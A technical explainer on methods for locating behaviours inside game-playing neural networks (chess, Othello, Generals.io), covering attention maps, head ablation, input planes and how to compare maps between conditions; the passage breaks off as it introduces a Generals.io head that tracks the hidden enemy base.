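# Locating behaviours in game-playing networks: head ablation, attention maps and input toggling

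## How a game network reads a board, and what it means to locate a behaviour

A game-playing neural network is a program that takes in a board position and calculates a probability for every possible move through a fixed series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the millions of numbers it multiplies by, called weights, and nobody writes rules such as "defend the king" into them. A network can therefore play well and show recognisable habits without anyone knowing which part of it produces which habit. Researchers use some fairly simple methods to find out. They compare which squares the network's attention heads draw information from in different kinds of position, silence the heads one at a time and record how the moves change, and switch single features of the board input on or off. Understanding these methods requires knowing what form the board takes inside the network and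 what an attention head does to it.

### From a board to planes and tokens

The usual encoding follows AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its input as a set of planes, each a grid the size of the board that carries one feature. For example, the plane for the player's own knights holds a 1 on each square where such a knight stands and a 0 everywhere else. Chess has six piece types and two sides, so twelve planes record where all the pieces are. Silver and colleagues added two planes for repetitions of the position and included these fourteen planes for the current position and each of the seven before it. They then appended seven planes that each hold one constant value across the whole board (the player's colour, the move count, four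 castling rights, and the number of moves without progress). That makes 8 × 14 + 7 = 119 planes for chess, compared with 17 for Go.

The encoding also turns the board to face the player to move and sorts pieces into "own" and "opponent's". Editing the own-rook plane therefore changes the rooks of whichever side is to move.

AlphaZero passed its planes to a convolutional network, a type built for images. Several later programs use a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which works on a list of units known as tokens. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced a chess transformer in which each of the 64 squares is a token. The tokens contain the same information as the planes, but each token holds all the features of one square, while each plane holds one feature for all squares. With White to move and a white knight on f3, the own-knight plane has a 1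 at f3, and the token for f3 has a 1 in its own-knight slot and zeros in the other eleven. An empty square has twelve zeros. Eight boards give 96 numbers per token, and the version for the engine Leela Chess Zero adds castling rights and similar facts, for a total of 112. Such facts belong to no particular square, so Monroe and colleagues copy them into all 64 tokens.

A list of tokens does not show which squares are neighbours, such as f3 and f4. The version of Leela that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* therefore attaches 64 further binary numbers to each square, marking the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move. A learned linear map then turns all the input for each square into a vector of 768 numbers.

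### What an attention head computes

These vectors, one per token, are the starting state of the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, attention first moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Information from f3 can therefore reach the vector for e5 only through attention.

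Attention is divided among heads, which work in parallel. Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector on square $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$. (This "value" is a vector inside a head and has nothing to do with the network's estimate of who is winning, which has the same name.) In the standard formulation, which Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review, the head compares the query of square $i$ with the keys of all squares and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

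$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 32 in Leela. The weights are positive and add up to 1. If there were only three squares, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and $z_i$ would blend the three value vectors in those proportions. An attention map is the set of weights for one chosen square $i$. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) draws it by colouring each square according to its weight.

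The layer then places the $z$ vectors of all its heads side by side and multiplies them by one more matrix, the output projection $W_O$. Multiplying a joined-up vector by a matrix is the same as multiplying each piece by its own slice of the matrix and adding the results, so the update to the residual stream is a sum with one term per head:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h z_i^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

Because of this sum, a researcher can silence, or ablate, a single head by removing or replacing its term and letting the rest of the computation run.

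The formulas also show that the query and key matrices determine where a head reads from, while the value matrix and the output projection determine what it copies. An attention map displays only the weights $a_{ij}$, which show where the head reads from, so two heads with identical maps can do unrelated work. Suppose a head on f3 puts nearly all its weight on e5. It might be copying the fact that a knight stands there, or that a pawn defends the square, or next to nothing, if the vector that comes out of $W_O$ is tiny.

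Unlike the textbook attention formula, Chessformer's adds a bias to each score before the softmax. A separate small network computes these biases from the whole board. Monroe and colleagues give the example of a white rook on c1. The query-key scores highlight important pieces, the biases highlight squares a rook's move away, and their sum highlights a pinned black knight on c5. Leela, the network Jenner and colleagues studied, has a comparable component called smolgen. Attention maps for both networks normally show the combined weights, so they don't separate the effect of the biases from that of the query-key scores.

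That Leela network also normalises the residual stream itself after each addition, rescaling the vector to a standard spread, so the stream is not exactly a running total. Removing an early term therefore also changes the scale of the other terms. Jenner and colleagues say this makes some techniques harder to apply but does not interfere with their own experiments.

### Policy, value and the missing search

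After the last layer, the network has one final vector per square, and two output modules read these vectors. They are called the policy head and the value head, though they are not attention heads. For each square, Leela's policy head computes one vector for its role as the start of a move and another for its role as the destination. The dot product of a start vector and a destination vector is the move's logit, or raw score. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of start and destination squares. Pawn promotions add 256 moves, because each of the 64 pairings of a square on the second-last rank with one on the last allows a choice of four pieces. This gives the 4,352 moves that Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, counts for the network Maia-3. Leela's policy head sets the logits of illegal moves to minus infinity, and a softmax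 turns the rest into the policy, a probability distribution over the legal moves. The value head estimates the outcome of the game from the current position. AlphaZero's value head outputs a single number between −1 (loss) and 1 (win), while Chessformer's outputs three probabilities, for win, draw and loss.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the policy unchanged, so a fall in one move's logit need not make the network less likely to play that move. Some studies report changes in a logit, and others report changes in log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a move with probability $p$. For example, a drop of 1.5 in log odds lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%.

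In a full engine, the network guides a search. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulated continuations for each move, using the policy to select which moves to explore and the value to evaluate the positions reached, and chose its move according to how often the search had visited each one. Studies of the network's insides usually drop the search and pass a position through the layers once to get a policy and a value. The policy still plays well on its own, and Jenner and colleagues put Leela's above 2600 on the rating scale of the chess site Lichess. Without a search, whatever produces a move must lie in that single pass, which has few enough components to test one by one. Findings about the policy apply only partly to the full engine, because the search can lead to a different move.

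### The networks that recur

Four networks supply most of the evidence.

| Network | One token stands for | Layers × heads per layer | Output for the next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero (version T82) | a square | 15 × 24 | a score for each start and destination square |
| Maia-3 (23M version) | a square | 8 × 16 | a score for each of 4,352 moves |
| Othello-GPT | a move already played | 8 × 8 | a score for each of 60 moves |
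| Generals.io agent | a patch of 3 × 3 cells | 7 × 8 | nine possible actions for each cell |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Jenner and colleagues retrained its T82 version slightly so that it takes only the current board as input, which makes it easier to prepare pairs of positions that differ in one detail. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses the same modified network.

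Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues built on the Chessformer design, takes the players' ratings as part of its input and predicts the move a human would play. Its largest version matches 57.1% of human moves in a standard set of fast online games. The correct prediction can be a blunder, if players of that rating tend to blunder in that position.

Othello-GPT, introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), is a small language model. Its input is a list of moves such as "A4", never a board, so its attention maps cover the history of the game rather than the squares. It was trained to predict a legal next move in games made of random legal moves, so nothing in its training rewarded winning, as *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out.

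Generals.io is an online strategy game in which each player moves armies over a grid, sees only the cells near their territory, and wins by capturing the opponent's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) presents an agent that beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The agent takes 38 planes as input, plus two tokens that hold the recent history of the opponent's total army and land.

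Board games have practical advantages for this kind of research. Litman notes that researchers can list every legal move and check the network's choice against a strong engine, neither of which has a counterpart in language. Chess engines' evaluation functions also contain ready-made definitions of human concepts such as king safety and mobility, which McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used for their tests in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. Researchers can also move a single piece and still have a legal position to compare with the original. There is less ground truth for Generals.io, where part of the board is hidden and the best hand-written program, by Straka and colleagues' account, already ranked below an earlier, weaker agent.

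### What counts as locating a behaviour

Locating a behaviour means naming a component of the network and showing that the behaviour depends on it more than on comparable components. The behaviour must be measurable, so "Maia-3 likes knight forks" (a fork is a move that attacks two pieces at once) becomes a claim about the logit of the forking move in positions where a knight can fork. The component may be an attention head, an entry in an attention map, or an input plane.

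Claims of this kind come in different strengths. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, a study of the language model GPT-2, ranks them on a ladder of five rungs, which carry over to forks as follows:

- Correlation: the component's activity goes together with the behaviour. A head puts high weight on squares a knight's move away whenever the network plays a fork.
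- Decodability: a simple model trained on the network's internal activations can tell whether a fork is available. The information is present, though the network may make no use of it.
- Intervention effect: changing the component changes the output. With the head silenced, the fork's logit falls, and falls further than when a randomly chosen head goes silent.
- Specific causal contribution: the damage falls mainly on forks, and other moves suffer much less.
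- Mechanistic role: an account of what the component reads, what it writes and what later layers do with it, with experiments to back each part.

It is hard to establish a specific contribution from an intervention effect. Huang found five heads in GPT-2 whose removal damaged performance on a word-copying task far more than removing random heads did. It remained unclear whether the damage was specific to copying. A comparison with an arithmetic task gave a p-value of 0.078, and a larger repeat gave 0.274. Huang therefore claims only an intervention effect for these heads.

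Attention maps alone can support only correlations. Kadem and Zheng review experiments on language networks in which researchers substituted very different attention weights and got the same predictions. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which fits human intuition, from a faithful one, which correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes. A head whose attention traces knight moves across a board suggests a highly plausible explanation, but the map doesn't show whether that explanation is faithful. Comparing maps between conditions (sets of positions that share some property, such as openings and endgames) gives better correlations, but it still doesn't show that the attention affects the network's move.

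Silencing heads can establish an intervention effect and, with suitable control moves and positions, a specific contribution. Switching an input plane is also an intervention. It shows that the output depends on a castling right, for example, but not where in the network that dependence arises, so it can locate a behaviour only when combined with measurements inside the network. Establishing a mechanistic role takes more than any of these methods. Researchers often add activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one the network computed on a different position. Small effects also need careful interpretation because networks are often redundant. If two heads do the same job, silencing either one may change little.

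Probes and sparse-feature methods address the same questions. A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from a layer's activations, and it is used to establish decodability. McGrath and colleagues used probes to find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, and they state that such results measure correlation, not causation. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves and conclude that all of them form an internal picture of the board. Sparse-feature methods start without a list of concepts and break activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Monroe and colleagues did this for two layers of Maia-3 and found features for forks and pins that respond most strongly on the squares involved.

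Researchers can locate a computation correctly and still be wrong about the behaviour. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers favour the winning move but its final output does not. The mechanism that represents future moves works much the same in these puzzles as in those Leela solves, but the late layers shift the choice towards safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counter this shift, Leela found the winning move in 71.7% of the cases.

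## What attention maps show

An attention map on a chessboard shows one head's weights for one position and one querying square. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers colour the 64 squares from purple for low weights to yellow for high ones. Their largest network, CF-240M, has 15 layers of 32 heads. With 64 querying squares per head, a single position yields 30,720 maps, so any published figure shows only a tiny fraction of them.

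For networks that take a list of moves as input, such as Othello-GPT, the attention map is instead a grid with a row for each querying move and a column for each move it might attend to. A move cannot attend to later moves, so the half of the grid for later moves is empty.

### Heads that follow pieces and moves

Monroe and Chalmers report that the attention maps of most heads in CF-240M match the moves of one kind of piece. When the query square is f3, a knight head gives high weights to e5, g5, d4 and the other squares a knight on f3 could jump to. Other heads do the same for bishops, rooks or kings. The four examples in the paper come from layers 1, 5 and 15, so the pattern occurs at very different depths. It also barely changes from one position to the next, and a knight head keeps its knight-shaped map even after every knight has left the board.

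L1H3 (head 3 of layer 1) always attends to the opponent's queen. L2H29 attends to squares of the same colour as the querying square, L15H14 spreads its attention about equally over the opponent's pieces, and L11H2 attends to the pieces that could move to the querying square. Heads like L11H2 appear in small and large versions of the network, but only in the second half of the layers, and Monroe and Chalmers infer that these heads use information about piece movement from earlier layers. Based on how the maps look, they also suggest that the same-colour head may help judge how freely a bishop can move, and that L15H14 may estimate the material balance or the stage of the game.

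In Othello-GPT the patterns run along the history of the game. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own version with eight layers of eight heads and sorted the heads into types. "Mine" heads give weight to earlier moves by the player whose turn it is, and "theirs" heads to earlier moves by the opponent. Some heads stay fixed on the first move of the game, and others on the last move or the one before it. The shares of each type, in percent, change with depth:

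| Layer | Mine | Theirs | First move | Last moves | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 28.8 | 0.0 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |

The split into "mine" and "theirs" fits what Hazineh and colleagues found with probes. A linear probe that classifies discs as black or white is right for only about 75% of squares at any layer, while the accuracy of one that classifies them as mine or theirs rises from 90.8% in layer 1 to 99.5% in the last three layers. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both colours in turn, so the relative description is more useful. The attention maps also narrow with depth, from the whole game in early "mine" and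 "theirs" heads to the most recent moves in later ones. Hazineh and colleagues conjecture that the network has largely computed the board state by layer 5. Consistent with this, they could change its next move by altering the represented board in the middle layers, but not in the last two.

The head labels need some care. Hazineh and colleagues name L6H1 as an example of a head fixed on the first move, but they count almost no such heads in layer 6. A "mine" head shows who placed a disc, who may not be its current owner because discs change colour during play. As long as neither player has to pass, "my earlier moves" and "every second move" are the same moves, so a map from such a game cannot show whether a head responds to ownership or just attends to every second move.

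A chess network that reads move lists has similar heads. Davis and Sukthankar, in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, examined Learning Chess Blindfolded, a network with 12 layers of 12 heads that learned from human games to predict the next move, and which picks a legal one 97.7% of the time. It represents each move by two tokens, the start square and the destination. Davis and Sukthankar ran it on 1,000 games from Lichess, cut each game off after 20 tokens (five moves by each side), and averaged every head's weights over all the games. This gave them one 20 × 20 grid for each of the 144 heads, which they sorted by eye into named patterns:

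- Big checkers (20 heads): the weight falls on all earlier moves of one player, much like the "mine" and "theirs" heads of Othello-GPT.
- Columns (7 heads): the weight falls only on earlier start squares, or only on earlier destinations.
- Window pane (7 heads): in the typical case, the weight falls on White's earlier destinations when White's next destination is due, and spreads about evenly at all other times.
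- Checkers (3 heads): the weight falls on earlier start squares when a start square is due, and on earlier destinations when a destination is due.

These 37 heads make up about a quarter of the network's heads, and 32 of them are in the first seven layers. To see when the move is determined, Davis and Sukthankar also applied the network's output matrix to the intermediate layers. By layer 9, the median similarity to the final output was already 92%. They take the overlap as a sign that the patterned heads and the choice of move are closely connected, and they leave open what the last five layers do. The overlap is only a correlation in timing, and it would look the same if other heads or the MLPs in those layers computed the move.

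Averaging over games also preserves patterns that depend on a token's place in the list, while blurring those that depend on the particular game. A head that always put its attention weight on the latest knight move would appear as a grey smear, because knights move at different times in different games. Three heads in the last layer look like this, and Davis and Sukthankar suspect that these heads depend heavily on the state of the board.

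### From "attends to" to "uses"

A bright square on a map may matter little to the network, because the map leaves out the vector that the head copies from that square. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) merges the value matrix and the head's slice of the output projection into one transformation, $f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O$ (leaving aside a constant term). The head adds $\sum_j a_{ij} f(x_j)$ to the vector of square $i$, and the paper measures square $j$'s contribution by the length $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$.

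Suppose that a knight head, queried from f3, gives e5 a weight of 0.7 and g5 a weight of 0.2, and that the remaining 0.1 goes to squares whose vectors are practically zero. To keep the arithmetic short, let the residual stream have two dimensions, with $f(x_{e5}) = (0.5, 0)$ and $f(x_{g5}) = (0, 4)$. The contributions are

$$0.7 \times (0.5, 0) = (0.35, 0), \qquad 0.2 \times (0, 4) = (0, 0.8).$$

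On the map, e5 is bright and g5 is dim, but g5 contributes more than twice as much to the update. The full update has a length of about 0.87. Removing e5 would reduce it to 0.80, while removing g5 would reduce it to 0.35. A contribution's length is also an imperfect guide to its importance, because two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long one may point in a direction that has no effect on the move in question.

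How often this matters depends on how much the vectors vary in length. In the language model BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that lengths typically range from 0.78 to 1.22 times a head's average, so the weights would be a tolerable guide. In one head, however, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The weights were most misleading for the marker that separates two passages of text. Heads give it very large weights, but the larger the weight, the shorter the vector tends to be (a rank correlation of −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words). Earlier researchers had noticed that changing these large weights hardly affected BERT's predictions.

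Such resting places are common in language models, where they are called attention sinks. A head's weights always add up to 1, so it has to put them somewhere even when there is nothing worth copying. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to show that the head's output can't be longer than the weighted sum of the value vectors' lengths. If the sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, and the other value vectors have length 1, the output's length is at most 0.19, and the head does almost nothing. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the sink's value vector is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer network with softmax attention has to form a sink on a task where it must act only after a trigger.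 A variant of attention without the softmax solves the same task with no sink.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that switches between the two states. If the previous token is an apostrophe, nearly all the attention weight goes to it. Otherwise the weight goes to the marker that opens the text. The opening marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head's output is large in the first case and very small in the second.

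The heads in Othello-GPT that stay fixed on the first move may be idle in this way. The maps can't show whether they are, and according to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), even the typical numerical signatures of a sink do not establish that a head is doing nothing. Chess networks with one token per square have no opening marker, so an idle head would have to concentrate its attention on some square or spread it thinly. In the first case, a reader of the map could easily mistake that square for an important one.

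Some of the pattern in a chess attention map also depends little on the pieces. In CF-240M, each pair of squares has its own learned vectors, which enter the attention scores, so a head can favour squares a knight's move away even when no knight is there. Another learned vector for each pair enters the values, so part of what the head copies from e5 to f3 may reflect the geometry of the two squares rather than what stands on e5. The biases in Chessformer and Leela depend on the current board but are still fairly stable between positions. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes Leela's smolgen as the same module as Chessformer's under another name. Monroe and colleagues found that in Maia-3 a head's biases for a given square correlate at 0.770 between positions, compared with 0.230 for its query-key scores. A knight-shaped map around f3 is therefore weak evidence that the network's move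 depends on a knight.

Finally, a bright square may reflect information that came from other squares. After the first layer, the vector on e5 describes more than e5. If e5 attends to h8 with a weight of 0.6 in layer 1, and f3 attends to e5 with a weight of 0.5 in layer 2, then f3 receives information about h8 even though neither of its own maps gives h8 any weight. For language models, Barbero and colleagues bound the influence of one token on another by multiplying the weights along each path through the layers and summing over all paths. A 15-layer chess network has $64^{14}$ such paths between two squares, or about $2 \times 10^{25}$, and a map shows only one step of them.

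### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers argued about the same inference in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with networks in which a recurrent encoder (a component that processes the text word by word, here in both directions) feeds a single attention layer. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Their results gave little support to either expectation. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a measure based on gradients was only 0.37. For one negative review, they constructed weights that moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the network's output stayed the same.

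When Jain and Wallace used a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. We would expect this rise if mixing is a large part of the problem, because a recurrent encoder mixes each word with its neighbours before the attention layer weighs it. A chess transformer mixes information between squares in every layer.

In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the weak correlations but reject the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand for one text at a time, without showing that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention may offer one explanation of a prediction without being the only one. They showed that some of the tasks could not settle the question because the attention layer was hardly needed.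 When they froze all attention weights at the same value, the score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

They then trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights, and used each set of weights to guide a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation. For diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, the original weights gave a score of 0.753, the alternative weights 0.503, and equal weights 0.404. But for a similar task on anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals. So trained weights often contain information about which words matter, but other weights sometimes do too.

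The disagreement has since shifted but not ended. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends saliency methods for finding which inputs mattered, since they were designed for that purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, concludes that the debate is unlikely to be resolved soon. Both sides accept that attention weights are a poor ranking of how much each input matters, and this is more useful to someone studying a chess network than the dispute itself. The networks both sides studied also had only one attention layer, directly before the output, whereas a head in layer 3 of Leela has twelve more layers between it and the move.

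### Features that combine weight and value

One remedy is to draw something other than the weights. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, a version of Leela with 15 layers of 32 heads. For each attention layer they trained a substitute called Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which divides the layer's work among 16,384 small units, or features, with 30 of them active on any one square. A feature computes weights $A_{ij}$ from queries and keys, as a head does. Its value, however, is a single number, $w_V \cdot x_j$, and it always writes in the same direction. Its activity on square $i$ is

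$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} \, (w_V \cdot x_j).$$

Each term of the sum is one square's contribution, and Lin and colleagues call the full set a z-pattern. In the earlier example, a feature that writes in the second of the two dimensions would have a term of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for g5 and 0.7 × 0 = 0 for e5, so a map of its z-pattern would show only g5.

Unlike the raw piece-movement maps, the features also depend on the pieces. One feature in layer 5 is active on squares that the player's own knight can reach, and its activity comes from the square where the knight stands. Lin and colleagues checked such descriptions against rules written in terms of the board. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active. The knight feature had 100% precision and 61.3% recall, and a bishop feature in layer 8 had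 98.7% precision and 85.8% recall. Recall was often much lower. A feature for squares of the same colour as the player's king had 100% precision but only 8.6% recall. Lin and colleagues attributed the low recall mostly to rules that are too coarse, so that several features each cover part of what one rule describes.

Three chess players, rated about 1000, 2000 and 2100, also scored features from 1 to 5 for consistency (whether a feature is active in recognisably similar circumstances) and complexity (how sophisticated the pattern seems). The comparison included single neurons from the original MLPs and features from transcoders, which are similar sparse substitutes for those MLPs.

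| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The Lorsa features were thus far easier to understand than single neurons, and the players found them slightly more complex than the transcoder features. The players saw where each Lorsa feature was active but, to keep the comparison blind, not its z-pattern, which is the information that sets it apart. Lin and colleagues left raw attention maps out of the scoring because a query-key pattern and a feature that includes the value are different kinds of object. The ratings therefore don't show that Lorsa features are easier to read than attention maps. A consistent feature may also have no effect on the move.

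To test for effects, Lin and colleagues intervened in a position where White's queen, supported by a bishop on d3, can mate at once by capturing on h7. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.75% and slightly prefers a pawn capture. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, are active on h7 and draw on d3. When Lin and colleagues cut the attention from d3 to h7 in all three, the probability of the mating move fell to 23.35%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution instead lowered it to 0.7%, but that reverses the signal rather than removing it. The bishop's control of h7 affects the move through these features, though the small drop from cutting attention suggests that it also does so in other ways. Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along a rank. It was active on g7 but not on h7, and copying its activity to h7, as if the rook defended that square too,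 lowered the probability of the mating move to 9.32%.

The position also contains a cause that attention features alone would not have revealed. White's own pawn on g2 has no part in the mate, but removing it raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Deleting one transcoder feature that marks this pawn raises the probability to 90.6%.

The substitutes account for more than 60% of the variance in the output of every layer they replace, but they are not exact copies. The Lorsa modules do worst in the middle layers, where the features miss a good part of what attention moves between squares. All of these results come from a single network.

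## Comparing attention maps between conditions

Many heads in chess networks keep almost the same attention map from one position to the next. When a map does change, the change hints at what the head responds to. To investigate, a researcher fixes the head and the querying token, collects the head's maps in two or more conditions, such as openings and endgames, and measures how much they differ. The network stays the same, so any difference comes from the input. Identifying which part of the input is responsible is harder, because openings and endgames differ in many ways.

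### Measuring a difference

There are several ways to compare two maps, written as lists of weights $a$ and $b$:

- Correlation is close to 1 when the same tokens stand out in both maps, and close to 0 when the maps are unrelated.
- A distance between distributions measures how much weight has moved. The total variation distance, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j |a_j - b_j|$, is the share of the weight that would have to move to turn one map into the other.
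- The location of the peak is the token with the largest weight. Researchers can compare it between maps or measure how far it lies from some object on the board.

These measures can disagree. Suppose a board had only four squares:

| Map in one condition | Map in the other | Correlation | Distance | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 | stays |
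| 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.24, 0.25, 0.25, 0.26 | −1 | 0.02 | moves |

In the upper pair, the head has become much less focused, but the correlation does not show this. In the lower pair, almost nothing has changed, but the correlation and the peak both suggest a complete reversal.

Averaging can also create differences between maps when the head's behaviour is the same. A head that always attends to the enemy queen has different average maps in openings and endgames because queens stand on different squares. It is safer to measure the weight on the queen's square in each position and average those weights.

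The choice of querying token can matter more than the choice of data. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), researchers ranked the heads of a vision-language model using a score computed from their attention. Rankings from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. When the researchers read the attention from different querying tokens, the median overlap was 49.

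### How much maps vary anyway

Two random samples of openings also produce somewhat different maps, so a difference between openings and endgames means little until we know how much maps vary within each group. Let $r_{AA}$ be the average correlation between two maps from condition A, $r_{BB}$ the same for condition B, and $r_{AB}$ the average for one map from each. The part of the difference that belongs to the conditions is then

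$$\frac{r_{AA} + r_{BB}}{2} - r_{AB}.$$

If attention maps from openings correlate at 0.8 with each other, maps from endgames at 0.7, and mixed pairs at 0.4, the average correlation within conditions is 0.75, which is 0.35 higher than the correlation between them. But if openings and endgames each correlate at only 0.4 among themselves, a mixed-pair correlation of 0.4 shows no difference between the conditions.

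Some heads vary little, or vary in ways that hardly matter. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) reports replacing 36 of a language model's 144 heads with fixed patterns fitted to each head's average map. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 4 to 5 percent before any retraining.

For chess, Monroe and colleagues measured the ordinary variation in Maia-3, separately for the query-key dot products and for Chessformer's biases, which they call geometric attention bias. In the larger versions of Maia-3, the small network behind the biases reduces each of the 64 tokens to 32 numbers, joins them into a list of 2,048, and compresses this list into a 128-number summary of the board. From the summary it computes 128 coefficients for each head, and these mix 128 templates, each of which holds one bias for every pair of squares:

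$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{ij}, \qquad b_{ij} = \sum_{t=1}^{128} c_t \, T_t(i,j)$$

The coefficients $c_t$ depend on the head and the board. The templates $T_t$ do not change after training, and all layers share them.

Monroe and colleagues ran Maia-3 on 30,000 random positions from fast Lichess games played in June 2019. For between-position consistency, they kept the head and the querying square fixed and correlated the maps from different positions. For within-position consistency, they kept the head and the position fixed and correlated the maps of different querying squares. The averages were:

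| Mean correlation | Geometric bias | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Between positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Within a position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The biases thus depend mostly on the query square, while the dot products depend mostly on the board position. Monroe and colleagues conclude that the biases mainly encode the geometry of the squares and that the dot products reflect information about the whole position.

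This split affects how to read any comparison of maps. A correlation of 0.3 between openings and endgames would be slightly above average for dot products but would indicate a large change in the biases. Averaging a head's maps over all 64 querying squares would preserve much of the dot-product pattern but remove most of the bias pattern. Dot-product maps from different querying squares largely repeat each other, so finding the same change in ten of them does not provide ten independent confirmations.

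The figures are averages over all heads, so a study of one head needs that head's own baseline. They also come from random pairs of positions, which can be from different stages of the game. If maps depend on the stage, two opening positions will usually have more similar maps than the average pair.

The combined map doesn't show whether the biases or the dot products have changed, but the two are easy to separate. By the softmax formula, for any two squares $j$ and $k$

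$$\ln \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ik}} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j - q_i \cdot k_k}{\sqrt{d}} + (b_{ij} - b_{ik}).$$

Suppose a head queried from f3 gives e5 twice as much weight as g4 in an opening, and half as much in an endgame. The natural log of the ratio falls from 0.69 to −0.69, a change of 1.39. If the bias term accounts for 1.20 of this and the dot-product term for 0.19, the change is mostly geometric.

Monroe and colleagues show that the bias in one last-layer head of their 15-layer Leela network changes with the stage of the game. It covers a wide range of piece movement early on and mostly king movement late in the game. They find that biases in general adapt mainly to global features like this rather than to the positions of individual pieces.

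But late positions differ from early ones in several ways. There are fewer pieces, the queens are often gone, and the kings have usually left their shelter. Any of these could cause the shift in the bias, and the two maps alone can't show which one does, a problem called confounding. The remedy is to compare positions that differ in only one of these respects, such as equally early positions with and without queens. If the king pattern appears only in the positions without queens, it depends on the queens rather than on the stage of the game.

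### A head that follows a hidden general

Straka and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind, using their Generals.io agent. They looked for heads that correspond to something a human player would care about. The best candidate was a head whose attention follows the opponent's base, called the general, which is out of sight for much of the game.

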